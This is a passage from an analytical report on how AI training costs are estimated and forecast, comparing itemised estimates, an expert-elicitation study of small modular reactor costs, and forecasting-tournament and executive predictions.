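DeepSeek's figure also leaves out staff and, as its report says, earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, compared citing this figure to quoting the cost of one part as the cost of a whole product. It estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, but that sum paid for all of the company's work, so it isn't the cost of DeepSeek-V3 either. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million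 dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

The $294,000 in that headline is for R1, a model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further to reason through problems. It comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* describes a run of 80 hours on 512 chips, but at $2 an hour that would cost only $82,000. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* lists the missing parts, which are a 198-hour run for an earlier version called R1-Zero and 5,000 chip-hours spent preparing data:

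(512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000) × $2 ≈ $295,000

BestHub gives the number of chips as 648, which would make the total $370,000, so 512 is almost certainly right. Readers can check this with simple arithmetic only because DeepSeek published more than the total.

The non-profit developer of the Olmo models published elapsed time as well. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that a single dollar figure poorly represents the resources a model takes. Pre-training used most of the chip-hours, but the team also had to run many experiments to find good settings for reinforcement learning. A full set of trials for another stage needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

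BLOOM and OPT-175B allow a rough test of the cost model. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate was 25% below this, and their amortised estimate was 65% below. BLOOM's reported $3 million covered the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate was $0.8 million to $0.9 million, and the rental estimate was $2 million. These errors are within the stated uncertainty, but two small models from 2022 are weak evidence of the cost model's accuracy for runs a hundred times as expensive.

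For GPT-4 we have only a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who according to TechSpot said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. This seems to contradict the $40 million estimate for the final run, but he may have meant the whole project. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million. If hardware was between 47% and 64% of the total, the project cost $140 million to $190 million, which fits his remark. But the remark would also fit a final run that cost far more than $40 million, so we can't tell from it whether he meant the whole project or the estimate is too low.

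### Estimates for models released since 2025

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price per chip, so it didn't need to estimate operations or utilisation. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low values give a cost of $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion. If the three inputs vary independently, an 80% range is about $200 million to $750 million. The estimate of the number of chips came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, which provide evidence about the size of a cluster that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

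Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 88 times the total for DeepSeek-V3. It priced those hours once at rental rates and once by depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. This agreement supports the price per hour, but it doesn't test the number of hours, which is the same in both calculations. Epoch AI derived that number from xAI's often vague public statements and from assumptions about how much larger the run was than Grok 3's.

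Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Doing that in 246 million chip-hours would require each chip to average 57% of its maximum 16-bit speed, which is higher than the 48% for BLOOM and the 15% to 35% assumed for Chinese developers. xAI may have used a faster 8-bit format for part of the run, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate. At 35% utilisation, the same number of operations would take about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million.

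The ranges are wider still for OpenAI's other models. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. For the video model Sora Turbo, the top of the range was a hundred times the bottom, which is so wide that the formula improves little on a guess.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) repeats a consultancy's estimates that each leading training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, rising to between $1 billion and $3 billion per model in late 2027. These second-hand totals deserve less weight than an estimate whose inputs a reader can check. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The most expensive run in it cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

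That maximum probably understates current costs. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI notes that its counts cover only models whose compute can be estimated, so its database could be missing a larger run. There appears to be no public compute estimate for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the newest models in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even a reliable count of operations would not be enough to price Fable 5.2, because Anthropic divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which differ in speed and price, and does not publish the proportions.

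Analysts have even less information about future runs. To estimate the cost of a run in 2028, they must assume its size, the price of chips that may not yet be on sale, and a level of utilisation that engineers have not yet achieved. Signed contracts can supply some prices, but the other numbers have to come from a trend or from someone's judgement.

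## The case for asking people with inside knowledge

Extrapolating trends and itemising costs both require data. A new technology may have no past costs to extrapolate, and the companies designing it may keep the prices of its parts secret. Small nuclear reactors were in that position around 2012, so for *Expert assessments of the cost of light water small modular reactors* (2013), Abdulla, Azevedo and Morgan interviewed the people designing them. *Exploring the Deployment Potential of Small Modular Reactors* (Abdulla, 2014) gives a longer account and includes the interview forms. How much the study shows about AI depends on how similar AI is to small reactors.

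### Why small reactors were hard to price

A small modular reactor produces less than 300 megawatts of electricity, while the large reactors on sale at the time of the interviews produced 1,000 to 1,600. Developers hope to make most of the plant in a factory and ship it to the site, which they expect to be quicker and cheaper than building it there. No American design had yet been built this way, so there were no past costs to fit a trend to.

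A top-down forecast that scales the cost of a large reactor by size might be wrong for the small designs, which put the reactor core and the steam generator in a single vessel. The record of large plants was also a poor guide. American plants begun in 1967 and 1968 cost on average more than twice what their builders had estimated, and those begun in the early 1970s more than three and a half times. Researchers also disagreed about whether costs were rising or falling. One study found that nuclear costs in developed countries fell about 6% each time installed capacity doubled, while another found that French costs rose as the country gained experience.

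Bottom-up estimates were limited by missing data. The vendors (the companies that design and sell reactors) were pricing their own designs part by part, but they kept the details private, and many of the parts had not yet been made. Outside analysts filled the gaps with their own judgement or with figures from large reactors, so their estimates were less independent of the top-down ones than they looked.

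### How the interviews worked

Abdulla and his co-authors interviewed sixteen experts face to face, for one to four hours each. Twelve worked for American vendors developing small reactors, three were contractors to those vendors, and one was a scientist at a national laboratory. They had spent an average of 28 years in the nuclear industry.

The vendors' staff could not discuss confidential designs, so the researchers specified two reactors from public documents. They based a 45-megawatt unit on a NuScale design and a 225-megawatt unit on a Westinghouse one. The forms gave each reactor's power, the dimensions of its vessel, and the number and length of its fuel assemblies, and included drawings. An expert who knew what a steam generator really cost could draw on that to price the public design while revealing only a total for the whole plant. The researchers also promised not to ask for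 proprietary data, to identify each expert by a number, and to destroy the recordings after transcribing them.

They asked about five plants: a large 1,000-megawatt reactor, a single 225-megawatt unit, and sites with one, five or twenty-four 45-megawatt units. For each plant they wanted the overnight cost, which is what it would cost if it could be built overnight, with no interest during construction. They defined this as the single payment, in 2012 dollars, that a customer would make to the vendor for engineering, equipment and construction. It excluded site work, new power lines and the customer's other expenses, known as owner's costs. They told the experts to assume an "nth-of-a-kind" plant, built after the vendor had recovered its design and licensing costs and learned from earlier projects. The experts were also to assume that the regulator had approved the plant and that it was in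 the southeastern United States.

The definition was necessary, but one expert's figures included owner's costs anyway, and the published results include a note about it. Another expert doubted that the regulator would ever allow several reactors to run from one control room ("I don't think this is doable"), but agreed to price the plant as if the regulator had allowed it.

The researchers first tested the questions on non-experts and added background information and visual aids as a result. They then ran another trial with one of the experts. Everyone received the same background, so the study cannot show whether it changed anyone's answers.

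Each interview began with a discussion of overconfidence, and the forms also warned about anchoring. The interviewer then asked for the lowest plausible cost. If an expert answered $3,000 per kilowatt, the interviewer asked why it could not be lower, and the expert could defend the figure or revise it. The interviewer did the same for the highest plausible cost and asked for the best estimate last, so that it would not become an anchor. Having to give reasons encouraged experts to think of cases they had overlooked, but they could keep their original range.

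Later in the interview, the interviewer returned to the same cost distributions in a different form, asking how likely each plant was to cost less than $4,000 per kilowatt and how likely it was to cost more than $6,000. Suppose an expert had first given a 5th percentile of $3,000, a median of $5,000 and a 95th percentile of $8,000. Drawing straight lines between those points gives a 27.5% chance of a cost below $4,000 and a 35% chance of one above $6,000. If the expert now put those chances at 45% and 10%, the new answers would imply a much cheaper reactor. The interviewer would point out the conflict and ask the expert to revise.

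This check can find contradictions, but an expert can be consistent and still be wrong. The forms also asked for the cost of the large reactor before the costs of the small ones, so experts may have anchored on the large reactor and adjusted from there, much as the outside analysts had. Asking half of the experts about the small reactors first would have shown whether the order affected their estimates.

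### What the sixteen experts expected

The experts disagreed widely, most of all about the smallest reactor. The third column of the table shows the range from the lowest 5th percentile any expert gave to the highest 95th percentile. The fourth is calculated with all sixteen experts weighted equally. Costs are in 2012 dollars per kilowatt. The construction times come from the fourteen experts who answered that question.

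| Plant | Experts' medians | Full range of the 90% intervals | Mean cost | Mean construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor, 1,000 megawatts | $2,600–6,600 | $1,000–10,000 | $4,900 | 57 months |
| One 45-megawatt unit | $4,000–16,300 | $2,000–25,500 | $8,500 | 33 months |
| One 225-megawatt unit | $3,200–7,100 | $1,800–12,200 | $5,300 | 38 months |

At the mean cost, the 225-megawatt plant would come to about $1.2 billion and the large one to $4.9 billion. The small plant would be easier to finance even though each kilowatt costs more.

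For the 45-megawatt unit, eleven experts gave medians between $4,000 and $7,700, while the other five gave medians two to three times higher and much wider intervals. Those five argued that some costs, such as that of the pressure vessel, shrink much less than power output does, which puts a very small reactor at a serious disadvantage. When the researchers asked about five such units on one site, three of the five lowered their estimates to about the level of the others, because the units could share systems and the larger order would make parts cheaper. Unlike a trend line or the estimates alone, these explanations show someone who doubts the high estimates which claim to investigate.

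The insiders, despite years of experience in the industry, also disagreed about the cheaper way to build a 225-megawatt plant. Seven thought that five 45-megawatt units would cost more than a single large unit, five thought they would cost less, and four saw little difference.

The experts agreed much more about construction times. All fourteen expected both small reactors to take less time than the large one. For the large reactor, thirteen of the sixteen median cost estimates were between $4,100 and $6,100. Given the industry's history of overruns, Abdulla and his co-authors suggested that the closeness of these estimates might be a sign of overconfidence.

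Most earlier published estimates for small reactors were between $4,200 and $6,100 per kilowatt in 2012 dollars. The lowest was $2,500, and one for a plant of five 125-megawatt units was $6,800 to $8,300. These estimates were well below what several of the insiders expected for the 45-megawatt unit, and most had no uncertainty range or a very narrow one. Abdulla and his co-authors thought the estimators had probably anchored on large reactors or consulted only a few experts.

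For the 225-megawatt unit, however, the published estimates were close to the insiders' mean of $5,300. Sixteen long interviews therefore barely changed the central estimate for that reactor. They mainly added a wider range and the reasons behind it.

### Costs that have emerged since

The best-known test of these expectations is a NuScale plant that a group of Utah power utilities planned to build in Idaho. It was to have six units of 77 megawatts each, or 462 megawatts in total. NRECA (2023), the trade association of American rural electric cooperatives, reports that the estimated construction cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or $20,139 per kilowatt. The target price for its electricity rose from $55 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The utilities and NuScale ended the project in late 2023, before construction began. The US Department of Energy told POWER, a trade magazine, that the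 project had not attracted enough utilities willing to commit to buying the electricity.

The figure of $20,139 per kilowatt is higher than every median in the study, but it measures something different from what the experts estimated. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026), which audited the federal funding, describes the project as a first-of-a-kind plant, whereas the experts priced an nth-of-a-kind one. The figure is also in more recent dollars, and project totals usually include owner's costs and often financing. A later article, Nuclear News' *DOE-NE's handling of failed CFPP* (2026), gives a lower total of $8.03 billion, or about $17,400 per kilowatt.

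A closer match comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company. According to Friess, Siddiqui and Ramana (2026), in *Small modular nuclear reactors for developing countries*, the TVA estimated in 2024 that a small reactor would have an overnight cost of $17,949 per kilowatt, falling to $12,471 for an nth-of-a-kind unit. That is a drop of about 30%, which can also serve as a rough correction for the Utah plant. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 2012 and 2023, and by slightly more up to 2024. Applying both corrections gives:

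| Estimate | As published, per kilowatt | In 2012 dollars | In 2012 dollars, nth-of-a-kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah plant at $9.3 billion | $20,100 | $15,100 | $10,500 |
| Utah plant at $8.03 billion | $17,400 | $13,100 | $9,100 |
| TVA | $17,900 | $13,100 | $9,100 |

The Utah plant most resembles the scenario with five 45-megawatt units, for which the experts' mean was $6,900. If owner's costs and financing made up a quarter of the Utah totals, removing them would leave $6,800 to $7,900, close to the experts' mean. But the quarter is an assumption, and the corrections together remove more than half of the published figure, so we can't tell from the Utah project whether the experts were right or badly wrong.

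The experts' estimates compare less well with the TVA's figure. That figure already excludes financing, and the reactor proposed for Tennessee is a 300-megawatt design, so the 225-megawatt unit is the fairest comparison. Subtracting a fifth for owner's costs leaves about $7,300, which is above all sixteen medians for that unit. At least one expert's 90% interval contained it. Most of the earlier published estimates, which had narrow ranges or none, missed it by at least as much as the medians did. The TVA's figure and the Utah totals are also estimates, for plants that nobody has finished, and nuclear estimates have usually risen during construction.

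The record on construction times is worse. Friess and colleagues report that a pair of small reactors in China took 108 months to reach the grid instead of the planned 50, and that two on a Russian barge took 13 years instead of 3. Argentina's CAREM, which has the same kind of single-vessel design as the reactors in the study, has been under construction since February 2014 and has reportedly stalled. These were early units and the experts were describing later ones, so 33 or 38 months may still be achievable once a vendor has had practice, although nobody has come close yet.

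### What laboratory staff know that outsiders do not

Outsiders are better placed to estimate AI training costs than small-reactor costs. Developers have trained enough large models to show a trend, and some publish their chip-hours. The case for asking insiders therefore depends on how much they could add to methods that already work to some extent.

People with inside knowledge could help most by supplying the inputs that outsiders have to guess. If an outsider estimating the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training had known that utilisation was 35%, but not known the price, the 80% range would have narrowed from about $5–15 million to $4.0–7.9 million. DeepSeek's own figure would still have been within that range.

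Few employees know all of these inputs. An engineer may know the utilisation without knowing what the company pays for chips, while the finance department has the contracts but not the list of failed experiments. The reactor study drew on people in project management, technical work, finance and supply chains, and an AI study would need a similar mix.

Insiders also know about plans, such as OpenAI's plan to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Some employees know how much computing capacity their company has ordered, so they know roughly how large a training run it could carry out next year.

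The reactor study's method could be applied fairly directly to AI training costs. An interviewer might describe a hypothetical developer that trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of them in reinforcement learning, on a commercially available chip, and finishes in mid-2027. The expert would estimate the amortised hardware and electricity cost of the final training run in 2026 dollars, giving low and high figures with reasons, then a median, and later the chance of a cost below $300 million or above $1 billion.

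An expert who estimates that an invented training run would cost $500 million does not disclose much, because the total could mean 250 million chip-hours at $2 each or 200 million at $2.50. This protection fails if the invented run closely resembles a real one at the expert's company, because the total then nearly reveals what the real run cost. The invented run's specification should differ from every known model but still require the same knowledge to price.

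Interviewers can also ask for ratios. An expert who won't give a dollar figure may be willing to estimate the ratio of a typical developer's total compute to the compute used in the final run. Outsiders' estimates range from 1.2 to 4, so even an approximate answer would help.

### Objections to relying on insiders

Confidentiality agreements are the most obvious obstacle, and careful questions only partly overcome it. The reactor vendors were looking for customers for a new product, so they had reason to let their staff talk to researchers. AI developers already have customers and are competing closely, so they may forbid staff to discuss even a hypothetical model. A company selling shares to the public, as Anthropic is, also has legal reasons to control what employees say about future spending. Researchers could ask employers for permission and publish only pooled answers, or they could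 interview former employees, chip suppliers and cloud companies. These people are easier to reach, but former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly and suppliers see only part of the cost. People who agree to talk may also differ from those who refuse.

*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined several studies and found that industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, while public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher. Insiders may also shade their answers to suit their employer, but that would not explain these higher estimates, since a vendor's employee has a motive to make small reactors look cheap. People who had worked on real projects may have known more about what goes wrong. They were less optimistic than academics but could still have been too optimistic, as the TVA's figure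 suggests.

Commercial interest can also push an estimate up. An expert at a company with a 225-megawatt design would benefit if a rival's 45-megawatt design looked expensive. Four of the five experts who gave the highest figures for the 45-megawatt unit worked for vendors. The researchers had promised anonymity to make the interviews possible, so they didn't name the vendors, and readers can't check for this bias.

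An AI developer might exaggerate training costs to discourage new competitors, or understate them to look efficient. Asking experts to explain their estimates helps somewhat, because others can then examine the argument behind a biased figure. Researchers could also ask each expert about several hypothetical developers and check whether the estimates favour the one most like the expert's employer.

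Overconfidence is a concern as well as bias in the median, since energy experts from the private sector have tended to be more confident than others. Overconfidence was common among nuclear experts of every kind. Across the studies that Diaz Anadon and colleagues combined, the gap between an expert's 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 58% of the median. Even if that whole gap lay above the median, it would not cover the average overrun of the American plants begun in 1967 and 1968, which was more than 100%.

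A shortage of independent employers weakens the evidence in another way. The sixteen reactor experts came from only four organisations, and colleagues share data, assumptions and mistakes. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent experts who would provide the same amount of information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of experts, m is the number from each organisation, and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. With four experts from each organisation and a correlation of 0.5, the sixteen are worth 16 ÷ 2.5 = 6.4 independent experts. If colleagues all make the same error, the sixteen are worth four. The even split and the correlation are assumptions. The number of frontier AI developers is also small, so a similar study of training costs would face the same limit.

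Adding a fifth expert from the same laboratory would help less than adding one from a laboratory not yet represented. Suppliers and former employees are also useful, because they have often seen several developers from the inside. None of this corrects an error that the whole industry shares. If every developer assumes that chips will get cheaper and they become more expensive, even a hundred insiders will underestimate costs. Comparing their answers with a trend or with an outsider's itemised estimate gives some protection.

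The most basic objection is that insiders know present costs but are asked about future ones. The experts in the study knew both reactor designs in detail, yet neither reactor reached a customer in the form they priced. Westinghouse had shelved its design by 2014, and NuScale's unit had grown from 45 megawatts to 77 by the time of the Utah project. AI plans change faster, and a training run in 2030 may use chips and methods that nobody has developed yet.

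One response is to ask insiders about technical characteristics instead of costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) argues that experts are good at judging these characteristics in new technologies but poor at estimating their costs. It describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much it must be customised for each site. The researchers then match the ratings to the rates at which costs have fallen for similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, although wider ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs.

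For AI, an interviewer could ask laboratory staff what utilisation they expect from the next generation of chips, or how long they expect a training run to last, and leave the prices and arithmetic to an analyst. Each question would then be closer to what the expert knows. But a forecast of utilisation reveals more about a company's engineering than a total in dollars does, so employers may be least willing to let staff answer the questions they can answer best.

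## How well forecasters have judged AI training costs

There has been one small, direct test of forecasts of AI training costs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity. One of the 172 questions was about spending on the largest AI training run, and the forecasts for the earliest dates can now be judged.

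### The 2022 tournament

Eighty of the participants were superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. The organisers put them into teams, which exchanged arguments in writing and summarised their reasoning on each question. Forecasters could revise their answers until 31 October 2022.

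For the cost question, forecasters estimated how much people would have "spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that each forecaster gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile, and that unreleased models counted. If no authoritative figure existed, a panel of experts would settle the outcome. The panel is useful because a developer may never publish its costs, but one group of experts could end up marking another group's forecasts against an estimate.

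Far fewer than 169 people answered the questions about compute and spending. Hadshar reports 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts, of whom only five or six specialised in AI. The organisers therefore pooled all the experts, so the tournament's "expert" figures partly reflect the views of people who study pandemics or nuclear war.

The experts first forecast much higher costs than the superforecasters did. After discussion, they lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The final median forecasts for 2024 were $60 million for the experts and $35 million for the superforecasters. The experts may have deferred to people with better forecasting records, or the arguments for low costs may have persuaded them. Technology companies' share prices also fell during 2022, which could have lowered forecasts without any discussion. The tournament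 had no comparison group that forecast alone, so nobody can separate these explanations.

### Why the forecasts were low

Forecasters with low estimates mostly took the cost of a recent training run and applied a small multiplier. At least two teams thought costs had levelled off. One wrote that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and that DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero and Google's 2022 language model PaLM were in the same range. Another put the cost of GPT-3 at $4.6 million and expected costs in 2024 to be similar to those in 2022.

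At the time of the comparison, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022. If so, Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. The later estimate of $40 million leads to the same conclusion. OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, so the forecasters had no public figure to check against.

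One team expected GPT-4 to be about the size of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. DeepMind's research had suggested that there would not be enough text to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, so the team concluded that developers would build smaller models and use less compute in the near term.

Another argument was that the trend in compute could not continue. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. A team pointed out that a run on this trend would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021, and would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of even the biggest companies. The team was right about this, but cost growth could slow a great deal and still be fast. Cottier and colleagues later measured it at 2.4 times a year. Most of the forecasters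 seem to have expected hardly any growth once they had rejected the tenfold rate.

Some of the other reasons were sound but had little to do with the tournament's question, which was only about the largest training run. Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce costs. These do reduce the cost of training a model of fixed ability, but developers can also use the savings to train a bigger model. One team thought companies would move to modular systems, with many small training runs in place of one large one. Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, made a related prediction to Fortune (2024) that there would be big closed models but many companies would adopt several small ones. Either change could happen without making the largest run any cheaper.

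A team also suggested that training runs longer than a few months are unwise, which might limit how much anyone could spend on one. A developer can get around this limit by using more chips at once. Others thought researchers had been showing off and companies would soon act more sensibly.

The forecasters who expected higher costs based their forecasts on what companies could afford, not what they had recently paid. They cited competition between rich companies, the money that AI products might earn, and the possibility of a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Public information was enough to show that the largest technology companies could pay far more than $10 million for a training run.

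### Eight years at different growth rates

Hadshar compared the tournament's answers with the inputs to a 2023 Epoch AI model that estimates when AI might transform the economy. Those inputs include current spending on the largest training run and how fast that spending grows. For current spending, the tournament's figures are median forecasts for 2024, while Epoch AI's is its estimate for 2023.

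Applying each growth rate for eight years shows how much the two inputs matter. The last column gives the year the cost would reach $500 million at the upper rate.

| Source of inputs | Starting cost | Growth per year | After 8 years, lower rate | After 8 years, upper rate | Reaches $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 6.4–11% | $57 million | $81 million | 2050 |
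| Experts | $60 million | 5.7–19.5% | $93 million | $250 million | 2036 |
| Epoch AI | $60 million | 34–91.4% | $620 million | $10.8 billion | 2026 |

The experts and Epoch AI start from the same starting cost, but their results at the upper growth rates differ by a factor of 43. If the superforecasters had started from Epoch AI's $60 million instead of their own $35 million, their result would rise only from $81 million to about $140 million. If they had kept their $35 million but used Epoch AI's upper growth rate, it would rise to $6.3 billion. Hadshar found the same pattern in the full model, where the starting cost made very little difference and spending growth mattered more than any other input replaced with the tournament's answers.

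Hadshar calculated the superforecasters' lower growth rate from their 5th percentiles, which typically rose from $10 million in 2024 to about $50 million in 2050, and the upper rate from their 95th percentiles, which rose from $70 million to about $1 billion. The resulting range can understate how much growth a forecaster thought possible. A forecaster who expected $35 million in 2024 but allowed for $1 billion in 2050 would be allowing for nearly 14% growth a year, more than the 11% in the table. Epoch AI's range is also an 80% interval, while the tournament's ranges come from the ends of 90% intervals. Neither issue is large enough to close the gap between the tournament's rates and Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI's lowest rate is 34%.

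The superforecasters' median forecast for 2050 was about $300 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, which would mean spending passed that median in 2025. A $1 billion training run, which looks likely before 2027 if it has not happened already, would match the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050.

Epoch AI's own input was also too low. It came from *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, an Epoch AI paper that used data up to mid-2022 and found that costs had roughly tripled every year across all systems. For the largest systems alone, costs grew only about 58% a year, and one version of that calculation used six systems. Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91.4% centres on about 60%, close to the slower trend. Cottier and colleagues later estimated growth of 140% a year, and even the bottom of their interval, 100%, is above the top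 of Epoch AI's range.

### How the 2024 forecast turned out

The organisers have scored 38 of the tournament's questions, including some on AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. Their summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute), gives no outcome for the training-cost question. The forecasts can still be scored unofficially against estimates of what individual training runs cost.

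| Run | Basis of the price | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| GPT-4 | Public cloud rental | roughly $80 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $2 per chip-hour | $62 million |
| GPT-4.5 | $1.50–3 per chip-hour | $130 million–1.2 billion |

Meta published the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, so only the price per chip-hour is in doubt. At $1.50 an hour, the run would have cost $46 million, which is still more than the superforecasters' median of $35 million. Their median was therefore too low however one prices the runs, but that alone isn't a serious fault, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's medians are too low half the time.

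The size of the forecasters' error depends on whether GPT-4.5 is counted. It very probably should be, because the question included unreleased models and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so most of its training probably took place in 2024. Without it, the experts' median of $60 million looks good, and the superforecasters' typical interval of $10 million to $70 million contains most of the cost estimates. With it, even the lowest estimate is nearly twice the top of that interval, and the experts' median is too low by a factor of at least two and possibly much more. The discussion in the tournament therefore seems to have moved the experts away from the right answer.

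In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a higher forecast than the superforecasters, and it was more accurate. She predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, based on OpenAI's 2018 trend and on what companies such as Google could afford, and gave $300 million as a conservative alternative. Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million falls between the two. Extending the superforecasters' median by a year gives about $38 million for 2025, roughly one-thirteenth of Grok 4's estimated cost.

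Cotra's forecasts for the years before that were less accurate. She thought it "quite likely" that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. No known run came close to either figure in time, but she expected the most expensive runs to be unreleased, and one of those could have cost that much. In 2022 she lowered her probability of a $1 billion run by 2025 because technology companies' share prices had fallen. Costs had been doubling about every nine months, but she expected spending after 2025 to double every two and a half years, and the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years.

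Cotra forecast alone and the tournament had around fifty forecasters, so their results can't settle which method is better. But she started from the resources of the companies involved, which gave her a reason to expect growth despite a recent plateau, real or apparent.

### Forecasters against a simple trend

On the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that even the medians beat the trend rule. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

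Training costs do not change slowly, so the result may not carry over. One can check what a trend would have predicted from the information available in October 2022. Starting at the $10 million that the teams believed in, and applying the growth rates that Epoch AI found in data up to mid-2022, the cost at the end of 2024 would be:

- about $28 million with the growth rate of the largest systems
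- about $120 million with the growth rate of all systems.

The lower figure is below the superforecasters' median, and the higher is twice the experts' median. Someone extrapolating in 2022 could have done better or worse than the forecasters, depending on which systems they included. The higher rate gives the better answer if GPT-4.5 counts, but using only the largest systems would have seemed more sensible at the time, since the question was about the largest run.

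The tournament's forecasters also erred in different directions on different subjects. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks, giving the actual results average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% respectively. Both groups overestimated how far the cost of hydrogen produced with renewable electricity would fall. It was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

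### Predictions by the heads of AI companies

AI company leaders know training costs that the tournament's forecasters had to guess. In an April 2024 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models cost around $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three. He said that models then in training would cost closer to $1 billion, and he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

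The figure for models in training was roughly right. GPT-4.5 likely cost between $200 million and $750 million, and the estimate for Grok 4 is within that range. The prediction for 2025 and 2026 looks too high if it refers to a final training run. Anthropic spent less than $6.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, excluding the cost of serving customers. A single $5 billion run would have taken more than three quarters of that, far above the 10% to 23% of research compute that final runs took at the three developers whose shares are known.

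If Amodei meant the whole cost of developing a model, or the price of the cluster, $5 billion is much more plausible. An interviewer in an elicitation would have established which cost he meant before asking for a number. Sam Altman's remark about what OpenAI's models had cost is also unclear about which costs it includes.

Unlike an elicited forecast, a chief executive's statement to a journalist is a figure or a loose range, usually without a probability, and nobody asks why the cost could not be half as much. The audience includes investors, competitors and governments. A high figure may help to raise money, and the speaker can say nothing when the honest answer would be awkward. News reports repeat the most striking numbers, so published statements are a biased sample of what leaders believe.

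A chief executive's statement about future spending may be a plan as well as a forecast. If a chief executive says that the company's next training run will cost $1 billion and then approves that budget, the prediction comes true without showing any skill at forecasting. Such statements are therefore useful for predicting costs over the next year or two, for which the company has already ordered the chips, but much less useful for predicting costs in 2030.

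Conditional predictions are even harder to score. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that, if trends continued, runs would soon cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. Two years later, no run is publicly known to have cost $2 billion. This does not prove him wrong, because he gave no date. If he had given percentiles for a specific year, his forecast could have been scored by now.

### Panel forecasts of data centres

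The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the fourth round, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the institute asked them to forecast the total capacity of hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 megawatts) at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2030.

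| Group or source | Capacity at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Experts, median | 92 gigawatts |
| Superforecasters, median | 86 gigawatts |
| Public, median | 83 gigawatts |
| International Energy Agency | 62–108 gigawatts |

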